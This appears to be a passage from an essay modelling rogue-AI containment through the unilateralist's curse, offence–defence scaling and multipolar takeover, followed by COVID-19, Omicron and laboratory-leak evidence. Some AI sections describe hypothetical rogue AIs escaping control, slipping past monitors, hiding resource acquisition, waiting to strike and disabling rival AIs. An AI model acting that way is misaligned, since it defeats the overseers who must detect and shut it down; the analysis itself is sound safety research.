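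In their main example, the step's true value is −1 and the members' errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each member then has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the step worthwhile. The chance that somebody takes it is 40 per cent with three members, about 50 per cent with four, and more than 99 per cent with thirty, even if no member is selfish or biased on average. In one of their invented cases, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols, nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead. In a real case, Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm.

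Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, under which members hold back enough to cancel the effect. A member could do this alone by asking what the step would be worth if everyone else had considered it and declined. In a version of the example where the true value also varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each member of a group of two should act only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold is 1. Members can also share their evidence and decide together, but this takes time, and sharing the evidence is sometimes the dangerous step.

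A reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support conformity. This objection matters for AI because conformity could also silence the one engineer who thinks a company's model is misaligned. We can calculate how often somebody will act, but whether that is bad depends on how often the action is harmful.

The curse can also apply to refusing to act. Bostrom and colleagues mention the Norse god Baldr, whom the underworld would have released if everything in the world had wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed there. A request to shut off a rogue AI could fail in the same way even if every host is honest. If each of thirty hosts has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly dismissing the warning, all of them comply only 54.5 per cent of the time, as in the worked example.

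More watchers would also raise more false alarms, which the worked example ignores. If each watcher had a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, three watchers would produce at least one false alarm in 14 per cent of months, and thirty would do so in 79 per cent. Hosts might then ignore warnings, which would make noticing less useful and havens harder to close.

The model of the unilateralist's curse assumes that members make independent errors and have good motives. AI companies read much of the same research, so thirty of them may provide fewer than thirty independent chances of a mistake. But they also stand to make money from a release, which would raise all their estimates of its value. The model also leaves out how members react to each other. Once one company has released a risky AI system, its rivals may decide that holding back no longer achieves anything.

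### When attack and defence both improve

The calculations so far hold everyone's abilities fixed, but during a takeoff attackers and defenders would both improve quickly. The offence–defence balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of attacking effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this ratio can change as both sides invest more. People often assume instead that it is fixed, so that if 3 million dollars of attack offsets 1 million of defence, 6 million should offset 2 million.

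One of their models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. If a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A at random and the defender finds D, the expected number of zero-days is A × (N − D)/N. Suppose there are 10 flaws and both sides make equal efforts. If each finds one flaw, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days, because the two have probably found different flaws. The expected number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten.

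When both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in a long border and a large enough one can cover all of it. They show that the pattern follows whenever four conditions hold. Full coverage of a point must stop attacks there, the defender must eventually be able to cover every point, the attacker must be able to exploit gaps before then, and an attack that fails at every point must fail overall.

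Missile defence probably does not meet these conditions, because interceptors sometimes miss and only so many can fly around a ship without colliding. If each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its missile, and a missile that gets through hits with probability Q, then A missiles against D interceptors land Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A) hits on average. Doubling both sides doubles the hits. Copies of a rogue AI could resemble either the flaws or the missiles. Repairing a flaw blocks every copy that relied on it, but if each copy has some chance of slipping past the monitors, increasing copies and monitors in proportion leads to more escapes.

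The zero-day model treats everyone with an interest in repairing the software as a single defender, so it applies only if they share what they find. Suppose each of thirty organisations independently finds a random tenth of the flaws. Together they find 96 per cent, against 27 per cent for three organisations. But if they don't share their findings, each is protected against only a tenth of the flaws. Finding a given flaw is a best-shot task, but an organisation benefits only if it hears about the flaw.

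If attackers and defenders use similar AI to look for flaws, they will tend to find the same ones, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show favours the defender. Among watchers, however, similar tools can create shared blind spots, which hurt when all the defenders miss something that the rogue AI can see. A rogue AI that came from the same model as its pursuers might therefore find few flaws that they could not, but be good at behaving in ways they fail to notice.

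In the model, no new flaws appear while the two sides search, and a flaw becomes harmless as soon as a defender finds it. Both assumptions make defence look stronger than it is, especially while AI is writing large amounts of new software and hospitals and small firms are still installing old patches. The model also includes only one round of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that the pattern would hold over several rounds, but they had not explored this in depth. During a moderate takeoff, the length of the early phase would matter a great deal, because a rogue AI could do its damage before the defenders reached the favourable part of the curve.

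Defenders also cannot count on the attacker to give up. In Varian's model of an adversary, the attacker stops trying if its ratio of costs to gains is higher than the defender's. This may discourage a burglar, but a rogue AI running on stolen machines has almost no costs.

### Many domains to defend

A rogue AI could choose where to attack. It might break into computers, manipulate people or help someone make a biological weapon. If success in any one domain would let it escape control permanently, defenders have to hold all of them. With five domains and a 95 per cent chance of holding each, they hold all five only 77 per cent of the time. Defence as a whole is then a weakest-link task, even if one excellent team can protect a whole domain. A thousand more software-security teams would not fix a weakness in the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

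Defenders must also obey the law, which a rogue AI can ignore. A security company usually cannot enter a stranger's computer to delete a copy, even when it knows the copy is there. But defenders can openly hire staff, buy machines and ask the police for help, while a rogue AI has to get all its resources without revealing itself.

This argument is strongest when a single success is enough. Defenders can stop a rogue AI's plan by blocking any one of its steps, so a plan with more steps gives them more chances. Suppose the AI can try three routes, and defenders have an independent 40 per cent chance of blocking each step. They block all three routes 66 per cent of the time if each route has four steps, but only 6 per cent of the time if each has one. Adding steps, for example by requiring a second person to approve large purchases of computing power, can therefore improve containment more than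 slightly strengthening each existing barrier.

The calculation leaves out what defenders learn from stopping the AI once. A failed attempt may reveal that the AI exists and how it works, which should make the remaining routes easier to guard. But a capable rogue AI would choose the weakest route first and might wait until it expected to succeed.

### Several powerful AIs at once

Later in a takeoff, a rogue AI's main opponents might be other AIs. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have written a draft on what they call the polarity problem, which is whether one superintelligent AI or several would shape the future. In their simplest model, the leading AI prepares an attack that would permanently disable the next one, which tries to have a defence ready in time. The leader ends up alone if

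attack time < lag + defence time.

The lag appears on the right-hand side because the follower starts later by that amount. The length of the takeoff cancels out because it is the same for both AIs.

Under this model, someone who expects the lag to be months and both attack and defence to take days might give the leader at least a 92 per cent chance of ending up alone. If the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3, all in the same units and with modest uncertainty, the leader's chance is only 0.3 per cent. A follower three months behind the leader would survive only if an attack took longer than three months plus the time needed for the follower's own defence.

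More AIs make it harder for the leader to win. The gaps between competitors tend to be smaller, and the leader has to divide its resources between more attacks and defeat every opponent. If it had an independent 92 per cent chance of defeating each one, it would defeat two opponents 85 per cent of the time but all twenty-nine of a larger group only 9 per cent of the time. An AI that does not know whether it is the leader also has more reason to defend itself, since another may be about to attack. However, if all the opponents run software with the same flaw, one successful attack may defeat them all.

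Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively consider a world with several superintelligent AIs safer for people than a world with one. If each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, they argue, a single winner leaves humanity with a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome, whereas a large population would contain some aligned AIs that could speak up for people. They admit that wars between AIs could also harm people. Their argument depends on each AI's chance of being aligned being fairly independent of the others'. If all developers use the same bad training methods, a population of a hundred could easily contain no aligned AI.

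By design, these models leave out containment, in which humans detect and disable dangerous AIs. They also treat any outcome in which several AIs survive as multipolar, whether or not the survivors are aligned. This is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes a balance of power will contain a rogue AI, because if defence is easy enough for weaker AIs to survive an attack by the strongest, a misaligned AI may also survive attempts to shut it down.

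## Pandemic evidence on many independent laboratories

We can compare these invented probabilities with the real record of infectious disease. Over the past few decades, many more laboratories have become able to identify dangerous pathogens, which should help people notice outbreaks. Many more laboratories also now store and grow these pathogens, which creates more places where an outbreak could start.

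### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 24 December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, sent a private laboratory a sample from a pneumonia patient who was not responding to the usual treatments. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response describes the case in *COVID-19* (2021), an expert review commissioned by the World Health Organization (WHO). Commercial sequencing, which reads a sample's genetic material, showed signs of a new virus similar to the one behind SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in 2003. The doctors could buy the test, so they did not need their own virology laboratory.

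On 30 December, the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices. The next morning, the business publication Finance Sina reported on one of them, and the news reached the WHO in three ways that day. Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control saw the coverage and emailed the WHO. ProMED, a website that circulates news of outbreaks, published a machine translation of the report, and a system that scans public sources passed it on to WHO headquarters. In the afternoon, the Wuhan commission published a bulletin describing 27 cases, and the WHO's China office noticed it.

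The three routes were not independent. Two began with the same news report, and all three depended on the Wuhan commission having put something in writing. The foreign watchers made it more likely that somebody would read a warning once it existed, but none of them detected the virus directly, because the known patients were all in Wuhan.

Taiwan and the WHO disagree about what the email conveyed. Taiwan CDC's *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (2020) responds to the WHO's denial that Taiwan had warned it of human-to-human transmission. Taiwanese officials said the email referred to atypical pneumonia, a term commonly used in China for SARS, and mentioned that the patients were in isolation. They said they expected health professionals to infer human-to-human transmission from these details, but did not state it because Taiwan had no cases yet. The Independent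 Panel describes the email as a request for more information, which by Taiwan's own account it partly was. The WHO's contact point replied only that it had forwarded the information to expert colleagues.

Taiwan could act at its own border without waiting for an answer. The same day, it began screening passengers on flights from Wuhan before they left the plane, assuming that the disease did pass between people. The WHO could question China, as it did from 1 January, and warn other governments, as it did on 5 January. But it needed China's agreement to visit Wuhan, and its first mission there took place on 20 and 21 January. Only the Chinese authorities could act at the source. They had closed the market linked to many of the cases by 1 January, but they did not publicly confirm human-to-human transmission until 20 January or lock down Wuhan until 23 January.

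Laboratories abroad needed the virus's genome to build a test without a sample. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost all of it by 2 January. On 5 January, a Shanghai group led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen submitted a complete sequence to GenBank, an open database. Edward Holmes of the University of Sydney released it on behalf of Zhang's consortium in an online post, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome*, dated 10 January, but the Independent Panel gives the release date as 11 January. The WHO published a first test protocol, developed with partner laboratories, on 13 January, according to the panel's background report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021). At least two Chinese laboratories therefore had the genome, or nearly all of it, at least five days before anyone abroad could use it.

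Chemistry World's *Chinese scientist who published Sars-CoV-2 genome without approval regains access to lab* reports that Zhang released the sequence without official approval. This was the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because the group that acted alone helped everyone else. If every laboratory had conformed and held back, the rest of the world would have waited longer for a test.

In 2024, the Shanghai centre where Zhang works evicted his team from its laboratory. The centre said it was closing the laboratory for renovation and safety reasons and had provided other space. Zhang said the offer came only after the eviction notice and that the new space was not safe enough for the team's research. He staged a sit-in and regained access. The eviction is weak evidence that Zhang was punished for publishing, because it came four years after the release and the centre gave another reason.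 *COVID-19 and China* (Lawrence, 2020), a chronology written for the US Congress, provides more direct evidence that sharing information carried risks in China. It includes episodes in which the authorities sought to discipline people who had publicly shared information about the outbreak.

### Omicron and the cost of reporting

In the first weeks of COVID-19, one government had authority over all the laboratories known to have samples. In November 2021, laboratories in South Africa, Botswana and Hong Kong found the Omicron variant at almost the same time. *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022) describes how the southern African teams found it.

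In South Africa the clue came from an ordinary diagnostic test that looks for several parts of the virus's genome. In Gauteng province, more and more infected samples showed no signal for one of those parts, the S gene. The earlier Alpha variant had produced the same pattern but was rare in South Africa, so researchers sequenced these samples first. On 19 November, results from eight of them showed a new lineage. Further sequencing found it in 29 of 32 routine samples from around the province.

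On 17 and 18 November, a laboratory in Botswana doing its weekly surveillance sequenced four samples with an odd set of mutations. The samples came from visitors on a diplomatic mission. Botswana's health ministry heard about them on 22 November, and the sequences went into GISAID, an international database, the next day. South Africa notified the WHO on 24 November, according to *Genetic diversity and spread dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 variants present in African populations*. That was five days after its own first sequencing result and thirteen days after the visitors in Botswana gave their samples. The WHO declared Omicron a variant of concern on 26 November.

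Most of the delay came before anyone had noticed the variant. Viana and colleagues estimate that the Omicron viruses they analysed had a common ancestor around 9 October and that infections in southern Africa doubled about every 5.1 days. At that rate, infections doubled eight times, growing roughly 260-fold, before the result of 19 November, and doubled once more before South Africa told the WHO. Noticing the variant two weeks sooner would have meant acting when there were about a seventh as many infections, whereas reporting it a day or two sooner would have gained little.

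Having laboratories in several countries also made it harder to keep the variant secret. If South Africa had said nothing on 24 November, the sequences from Botswana would still have been in GISAID, and there would still have been an infected traveller in Hong Kong. A government gains less by hiding a discovery if it expects its neighbours to make the same one within days.

But when Botswana and South Africa reported Omicron, Britain, the United States, members of the European Union and many other countries responded within days by banning or restricting travel from southern Africa. The variant was already elsewhere by then, and 87 countries had found it by 16 December. *SARS‐CoV‐2 Omicron variant*, a paper from December 2021, reports that the variant had probably spread in western Europe before laboratories detected it in southern Africa. If so, European laboratories missed a variant that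 those in Botswana and South Africa caught, and the bans penalized the countries that had been watching more closely.

If such a ban keeps out nine in ten infected travellers, the outbreak at home starts from a tenth as many imported cases, which delays it by log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings. That is 17 days with Omicron doubling every 5.1 days, and 9 days with the 2.8-day doubling time estimated for Gauteng. These figures are close to an upper limit for a ban that strict, because they assume that no infected person arrived before it began or brought the variant in from a third country. A delay of a week or two can help hospitals prepare for a wave of patients, but it does not keep the variant out.

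Harm to a country that reports an outbreak could discourage the next report. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, surveyed 56 field epidemiologists working in 19 countries and territories and interviewed 16 of them. Half of the respondents said staff shortages had a high impact on reporting, the largest share for any barrier. Economic and reputational worries also discouraged reporting. The survey was small and was not about Omicron, and many respondents worked in local or provincial offices, whereas national governments usually decide whether to tell the WHO. It therefore supports the general idea that people report less when reporting could have harmful consequences, but it cannot show whether the bans of 2021 made any government slower to report.

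Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) write in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* that governments must report certain animal diseases within 24 hours of confirming them, and risk trade bans and fines if they delay. They find no tangible penalty for reporting human disease late. A government with a new human variant may therefore lose more by reporting it promptly than by waiting.

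### Escapes from laboratories

Dhawan and colleagues are mainly concerned with accidents. They count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 caused cases in the community and 29 caused deaths. Six were escapes of the SARS virus after the 2003 epidemic had ended, all from three laboratories. Two of these laboratories were at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), which requires double-door entry, filtered air and lower air pressure inside than outside. The third was at BSL-4, the strictest level.

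In Singapore in August 2003, a graduate student working on West Nile virus caught SARS because SARS virus had contaminated the samples. Investigators found poor records, faulty equipment and too little training. The student had exposed 84 people, none of whom fell ill. In December, a scientist at the BSL-4 laboratory in Taipei found a leaking waste bag and, in a hurry to catch a flight, cleaned up the spill badly. The scientist then flew to a conference in Singapore while infected. WHO investigators found that staff worked 12- to 14-hour shifts and that the laboratory had no procedure for reporting incidents.

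The other four infections came from the same institute in Beijing in 2004. A student there, who did not work with SARS, fell ill in March and travelled home by train. Her mother caught the disease while caring for her and died. A nurse who treated the student also caught it and infected five more people. Investigators later found that two other students had caught SARS in February, apparently because one of them had failed to kill the virus in a sample before taking it to a microscope room. Both were in hospital that month, so the institute may have known about their infections well before officials disclosed them. In all, 11 people fell ill, and the authorities quarantined 747.

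Quarantine contained all of these escapes, although the Beijing outbreak passed through three generations of infection first. In the worked example of containment, every builder had the same 1 per cent chance of an accident, but one of these three laboratories produced four of the six escapes. How much another laboratory adds to the total risk could therefore depend heavily on how careful it is.

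The escape with the widest consequences may have been the 1977 influenza. An H1N1 strain appeared in north-eastern China that May and spread around the world. H1N1 had disappeared from people in 1957, so those under about 20 had no immunity and were the most affected. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* sets out the genetic case for a research origin. Influenza mutates constantly as it spreads, yet the genes of the 1977 strain were almost identical to those of strains from 1950, so somebody had probably kept it in a freezer. Many of the 1977 samples were also sensitive to temperature, which Dhawan and colleagues describe as typical of the weakened viruses used in live-vaccine research.

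Either a laboratory accident or a live-vaccine trial would fit this evidence. Laboratories had reason to work on such vaccines because H1N1 had broken out at Fort Dix, a US army base, in 1976 and governments feared an epidemic. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* recounts that experts meeting at the WHO that April urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from the Fort Dix virus. If a vaccine project released the 1977 strain, then work meant to prevent an epidemic caused one. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied there had been an accident, and *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* still calls the research-origin theories unconfirmed. The genetic evidence makes some kind of human release by far the most likely explanation, but nobody has identified the laboratory or trial responsible.

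Tracing a leak is often difficult because whoever handled the pathogen has the best evidence and a reason to withhold it. After anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat, refused to let independent scientists investigate, and did not admit the accident for thirteen years. Even in an open society, tracing can be harder when more organizations handle the same pathogen. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in England, where a research institute and the vaccine manufacturer Merial both worked with the same strain. Investigators found a damaged waste pipe between the two, but each blamed the other, and it remains uncertain which released the virus.

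Scientists also disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Dhawan and colleagues report that a WHO advisory group considers spread from animals the best-supported hypothesis, but cannot exclude a laboratory accident because it did not receive all the information it requested. The other cases show that laboratory escapes happen, wherever COVID-19 came from.

### How many laboratories there are, and who checks them

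Nobody keeps a complete international register of high-containment laboratories. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) compares the available counts. One study found 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States. It also found 110 BSL-4 laboratories, but the WHO reported only 43. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* counted 69, including laboratories that were planned or under construction. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that this total had risen from 59 in 2021, and the number of countries from 23 to 27.

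The disagreement is large enough to affect any estimate of risk. Suppose each BSL-4 laboratory had a 0.2 per cent chance of an escape in a given year, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of at least one escape would be 8 per cent with 43 laboratories and 20 per cent with 110. These counts also leave out some people who handle dangerous organisms. In 2019, an animal vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella* bacteria in its waste gas. By late 2020, more than 10,500 people had tested positive.

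The real accident rate is not known either. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* explains that every published list of accidents is incomplete, partly because they depend on laboratories reporting their own accidents. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a study that found 309 incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2021, or about 14 a year, most of which involved procedural errors by staff. In Canada, where laboratories are required to report, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) counted 40 exposures in one year, or 3.8 for every 100 active licences, and two suspected infections. Canada is unlikely to account for a seventh of the world's laboratory infections, so other countries are probably missing or not publishing many of theirs.

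National oversight varies. The King's College London project scored countries on biosafety, which concerns accidents, and Garbuglia and colleagues report scores from 18 for Australia and Canada to 1 for Saudi Arabia. They also report that about 92 per cent of countries with a BSL-3 laboratory have no guidelines for dual-use research, which could be misused to cause harm. Of the 34 African countries with such a laboratory, 32 lack biosafety regulations or mandatory training. Richer countries also have gaps in oversight. CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* found that some American laboratories doing BSL-3 research are not registered with the government, because neither of the two main federal programmes covers their work.

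CIDRAP's *Federal report* gives a more favourable picture, in which nine of ten selected G20 members have biosafety guidance with key features similar to those of the American programme. However, GAO, the US government's audit office, compared only the contents of the guidance documents and did not evaluate enforcement. The laboratories in Singapore and Taipei also had the right biosafety levels on paper.

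### Watching without handling

The accidents came from places that stored, grew or studied live organisms, whereas much of the benefit for detection came from reading and sharing genetic sequences. A country can expand one of these capabilities much more than the other. After the new virus's genetic sequence was released in January 2020, a laboratory anywhere could design a test for it without a sample. The Independent Panel's background report recommends giving more places fast local access to sequencing, which does not require them to grow dangerous viruses.

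Garbuglia and colleagues point out that the protection a laboratory needs depends on the procedure as well as the pathogen. Growing a virus produces large amounts of live material, while for sequencing, staff can kill the virus in the sample first. But attempts to kill a pathogen can fail, as they did in Beijing and, with anthrax, at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014.

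Some laboratories that monitor for outbreaks must also handle live pathogens. The Science for Africa Foundation argues that more BSL-3 laboratories would help Africa detect and respond to disease. India has been building them quickly. *A framework for evaluating biosafety and biosecurity* notes that laboratories need BSL-3 protection to test samples from an unknown outbreak, but that the rapid expansion has raised safety concerns because staff ability varies between laboratories.

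Even checking whether laboratories can detect a virus may spread it. In 2005, laboratories in 18 countries received samples meant to test their skill at identifying viruses, which by mistake included H2N2 influenza. H2N2 had not circulated since 1968, so people born after that year were unlikely to have immunity. The CDC and the WHO told the laboratories to destroy the samples. The virus would have reached more places if more laboratories had joined the testing scheme.

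A second laboratory can also catch the first one's mistake. In 2014, a CDC laboratory contaminated a mild influenza strain with the far more dangerous H5N1 and sent the culture to a US Department of Agriculture laboratory, where staff tested it and discovered the contamination. By then, the virus was already in their building. Watchers who work only with sequences would receive a wrong file from a mistaken delivery, rather than a live virus. This is one reason to favour having many watchers and few handlers, in AI as in virology.

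## Pandemic evidence on uneven national capacity and failed coordination

Doctors in Wuhan could buy a test, but only governments could close markets, screen flights or order a lockdown, and some governments seemed much better equipped than others. In October 2019, two months before the first notices from Wuhan, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for an epidemic. According to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*, the scores combine answers to 140 questions, grouped into 34 indicators and six categories. Five cover prevention, detection, rapid response, health care and compliance with international norms. The sixth, "risk environment", covers factors such as government effectiveness and how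 well people could cope with a shock.

The United States ranked first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom ranked second. The average score was 40.2, and NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) warned that no country was fully prepared. By the end of 2021, both top-ranked countries had recorded more than 2,000 COVID-19 deaths per million people, far more than many countries with lower scores. One warning sign in the American results was a rank of only 19th for risk environment. NTI's *Risky Business* explains that the Index used public information about national capacity and did not consider how individual American states tested people or reported the results.

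### Preparedness scores and deaths

The first comparisons made preparation look useless or even harmful. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores on both measures with their reported deaths per million up to July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths. The correlation was 0.31 for the Global Health Security index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review of national capacity run by WHO.

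These comparisons were biased against well-prepared countries. Countries with good laboratories detect more of their COVID-19 deaths, and countries that can afford good laboratories tend to have more old people, who are far more likely to die of the disease. Early comparisons were also misleading. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that the correlation between scores and death rates in the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

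Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, tried to remove such distortions for 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research centre, that account for infections and deaths countries missed. They studied infections per person separately from deaths per infection, because preventing infection is different from keeping patients alive. They adjusted for factors that governments cannot quickly change, including season, altitude, income and population density for infections, and age, body weight, smoking and air pollution for deaths per infection. They then tested 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society one at a time.

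Neither the Index nor the Joint External Evaluation predicted infections or deaths per infection. Higher trust predicted fewer infections, but trust did not predict deaths per infection. If the relationship with infections is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented 12.9 per cent of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented 40.3 per cent. Trust might make people more willing to follow health advice, and countries with more trust vaccinated more people, at least among those rich enough to have plenty of vaccine. Distrustful societies also tended to be more unequal and more corrupt, so trust may partly be a proxy for other factors. The background factors left about 61 per cent of the variation in infections unexplained.

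Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a more favourable conclusion about preparedness. They studied excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, in 183 countries during 2020 and 2021. For each country they calculated

ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (uᵢ × pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the number of people in age group i and uᵢ is the American COVID-19 death rate for that group. The bottom line is the number of deaths the country would have had at American death rates.

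Suppose, for illustration, that the American rate is 1 per cent for old people and 0.05 per cent for everyone else. Two countries each have 10 million people and 12,000 excess deaths, but 20 per cent of people are old in one and 4 per cent in the other. At American rates, the older country would have had 24,000 deaths and the younger one 8,800. The ratios of actual deaths to these figures are 0.5 and 1.36, so the younger country did almost three times as badly even though the same share of its people died.

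This adjustment changed the correlation between scores and excess deaths from 0.11 to −0.39. After accounting for income, each extra five points on the Index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.37). The world average ratio was 1.79. The United States still did badly, with the 41st-lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues attribute this partly to states adopting different policies and to early rules that slowed testing.

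Ledesma and colleagues' result depends on whose death estimates are right. They too used IHME's, and the relationship disappeared when they switched to estimates by WHO or *The Economist*. In countries scoring below 40 on the Index, IHME's estimates were generally two to three times WHO's. Many of these countries register few of their deaths, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues have a reasonable argument for the higher figures, since a study of bodies in Zambia found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the country had reported. But the evidence that preparation saved lives still comes largely from countries with poor death records. Three of the eight authors also worked at NTI, which helped create the Index.

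Both studies used IHME's estimates, so different death counts cannot explain why they disagree. Ledesma and colleagues measured total deaths, whereas Bollyky and colleagues split them into infections and deaths per infection. Preparedness might reduce each by too little to detect but still detectably reduce the total. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for smoking, body weight and other conditions that good public health might have improved before the pandemic, which could hide some of the benefit of public health.

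Later work also gives a mixed answer. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, adjusted for how complete each country's figures were and found that a 10 per cent higher Index score went with a 15.7 per cent lower death rate after 100 days and a 10.3 per cent lower one after 300. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided the most heavily modelled figures by studying only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship weakened when they compared countries only within the rich group or within the emerging group. Some weakening is unsurprising, because smaller groups make any relationship harder to detect, but it still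 suggests that the Index partly measures how developed a country is.

The parts of the Index are more informative than the total. Ledesma and colleagues found a correlation of −0.60 between government effectiveness and their death ratio, but only −0.14 for the strength of laboratory systems and −0.03 for emergency operations. In Jang and colleagues' analysis of 2021, only early detection and risk environment were clearly related to excess deaths. Early warning therefore seems to have helped, but governments also had to be able to use it.

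National death rates also don't measure how much a country helped others. Britain did badly at home, but a British trial showed in June 2020 that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among severely ill patients, and doctors everywhere could use the result. Finding a treatment is a best-shot task, and a country can do it well while failing to control its own outbreak.

### The duty to report

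Governments also had legal duties to one another under the International Health Regulations, which bound 196 countries when COVID-19 began. The regulations require a government to assess reports of urgent health events within 48 hours, and to notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment if an event might be an international emergency. Governments must report any event that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must always report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza.

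Someone who answers yes to the question about travel and trade is predicting that the report will hurt their own country. To limit this harm, the Regulations require countries that seriously disrupt travel to give WHO their reasons within 48 hours, but the travel bans over Omicron show that this offers little protection.

WHO can also ask a government about rumours, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours. WHO asked China about the cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January. WHO cannot fine a country for being late or send inspectors without that country's consent, so the duty to report is hard to enforce against the governments most reluctant to fulfil it.

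### The lost month

On 30 January 2020, WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, the highest alert the International Health Regulations then allowed. A week earlier, its expert committee had split over whether to declare one, and the Regulations had no lower level of alert for WHO to use in the meantime. By the time of the declaration, WHO knew of 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.

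The Independent Panel called February 2020 a lost month. It found that many governments waited to see what would happen, although they had enough information to act. Confirmed cases outside China rose from 98 on 30 January to about 37,000 by 11 March, when WHO first described the outbreak as a pandemic. At that rate, cases double every 4.8 days and grow about 65-fold over February. More testing accounts for some of this growth, but even if the virus had spread much more slowly, a month's delay would have left governments with a much larger outbreak to contain.

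South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first case around 20 January, and both had plenty of capable laboratories. South Korean officials met test manufacturers on 27 January, allowed several companies to develop tests, and approved the first commercial test on 4 February. In the United States, the CDC designed a test and sent kits to state laboratories, many of which found that the kits did not work. Federal emergency rules prevented most other laboratories from using their own tests until 29 February, so the CDC's mistake held up testing across the country and America's many laboratories were of little use.

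### Masks and vaccines

As supplies ran short, the World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports by late April 2020, mostly of masks, medicines and medical equipment. The restrictions made sense for governments worried about their own hospitals, but together they made it harder to send supplies to wherever the outbreak was worst, and countries without factories had nothing to withhold in return.

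Vaccine development went extremely well. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after Zhang's group released the genome. As with dexamethasone, a few excellent teams were enough. Distribution went much less well. By mid-November 2020, high-income countries, with 14 per cent of the world's population, had reserved 51 per cent of the doses on order. COVAX, an international scheme to share vaccines fairly, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little over 900 million.

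COVAX relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, the Serum Institute. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the government kept the institute's doses for domestic use, and exports did not resume until the autumn. At the end of 2021, 58 per cent of the world's people had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than 10 per cent in low-income countries.

Rich countries had some reason to share vaccines, since a virus that spreads freely abroad can produce new variants. But a dose given at home prevented severe illness there immediately, while the benefit of a dose given abroad was uncertain and shared by everyone. A realistic prospect of eradicating the virus might have persuaded governments to pool their supplies, but the vaccines could not eradicate it because vaccinated people could still catch it and pass it on.

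### How smallpox ended

Smallpox is the clearest case of countries completing a weakest-link task. The Soviet Union proposed worldwide eradication in 1958, and WHO's members agreed to it a year later but provided little money. When WHO began a much more intensive programme in 1967, 10 to 15 million people were still catching smallpox every year. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977.

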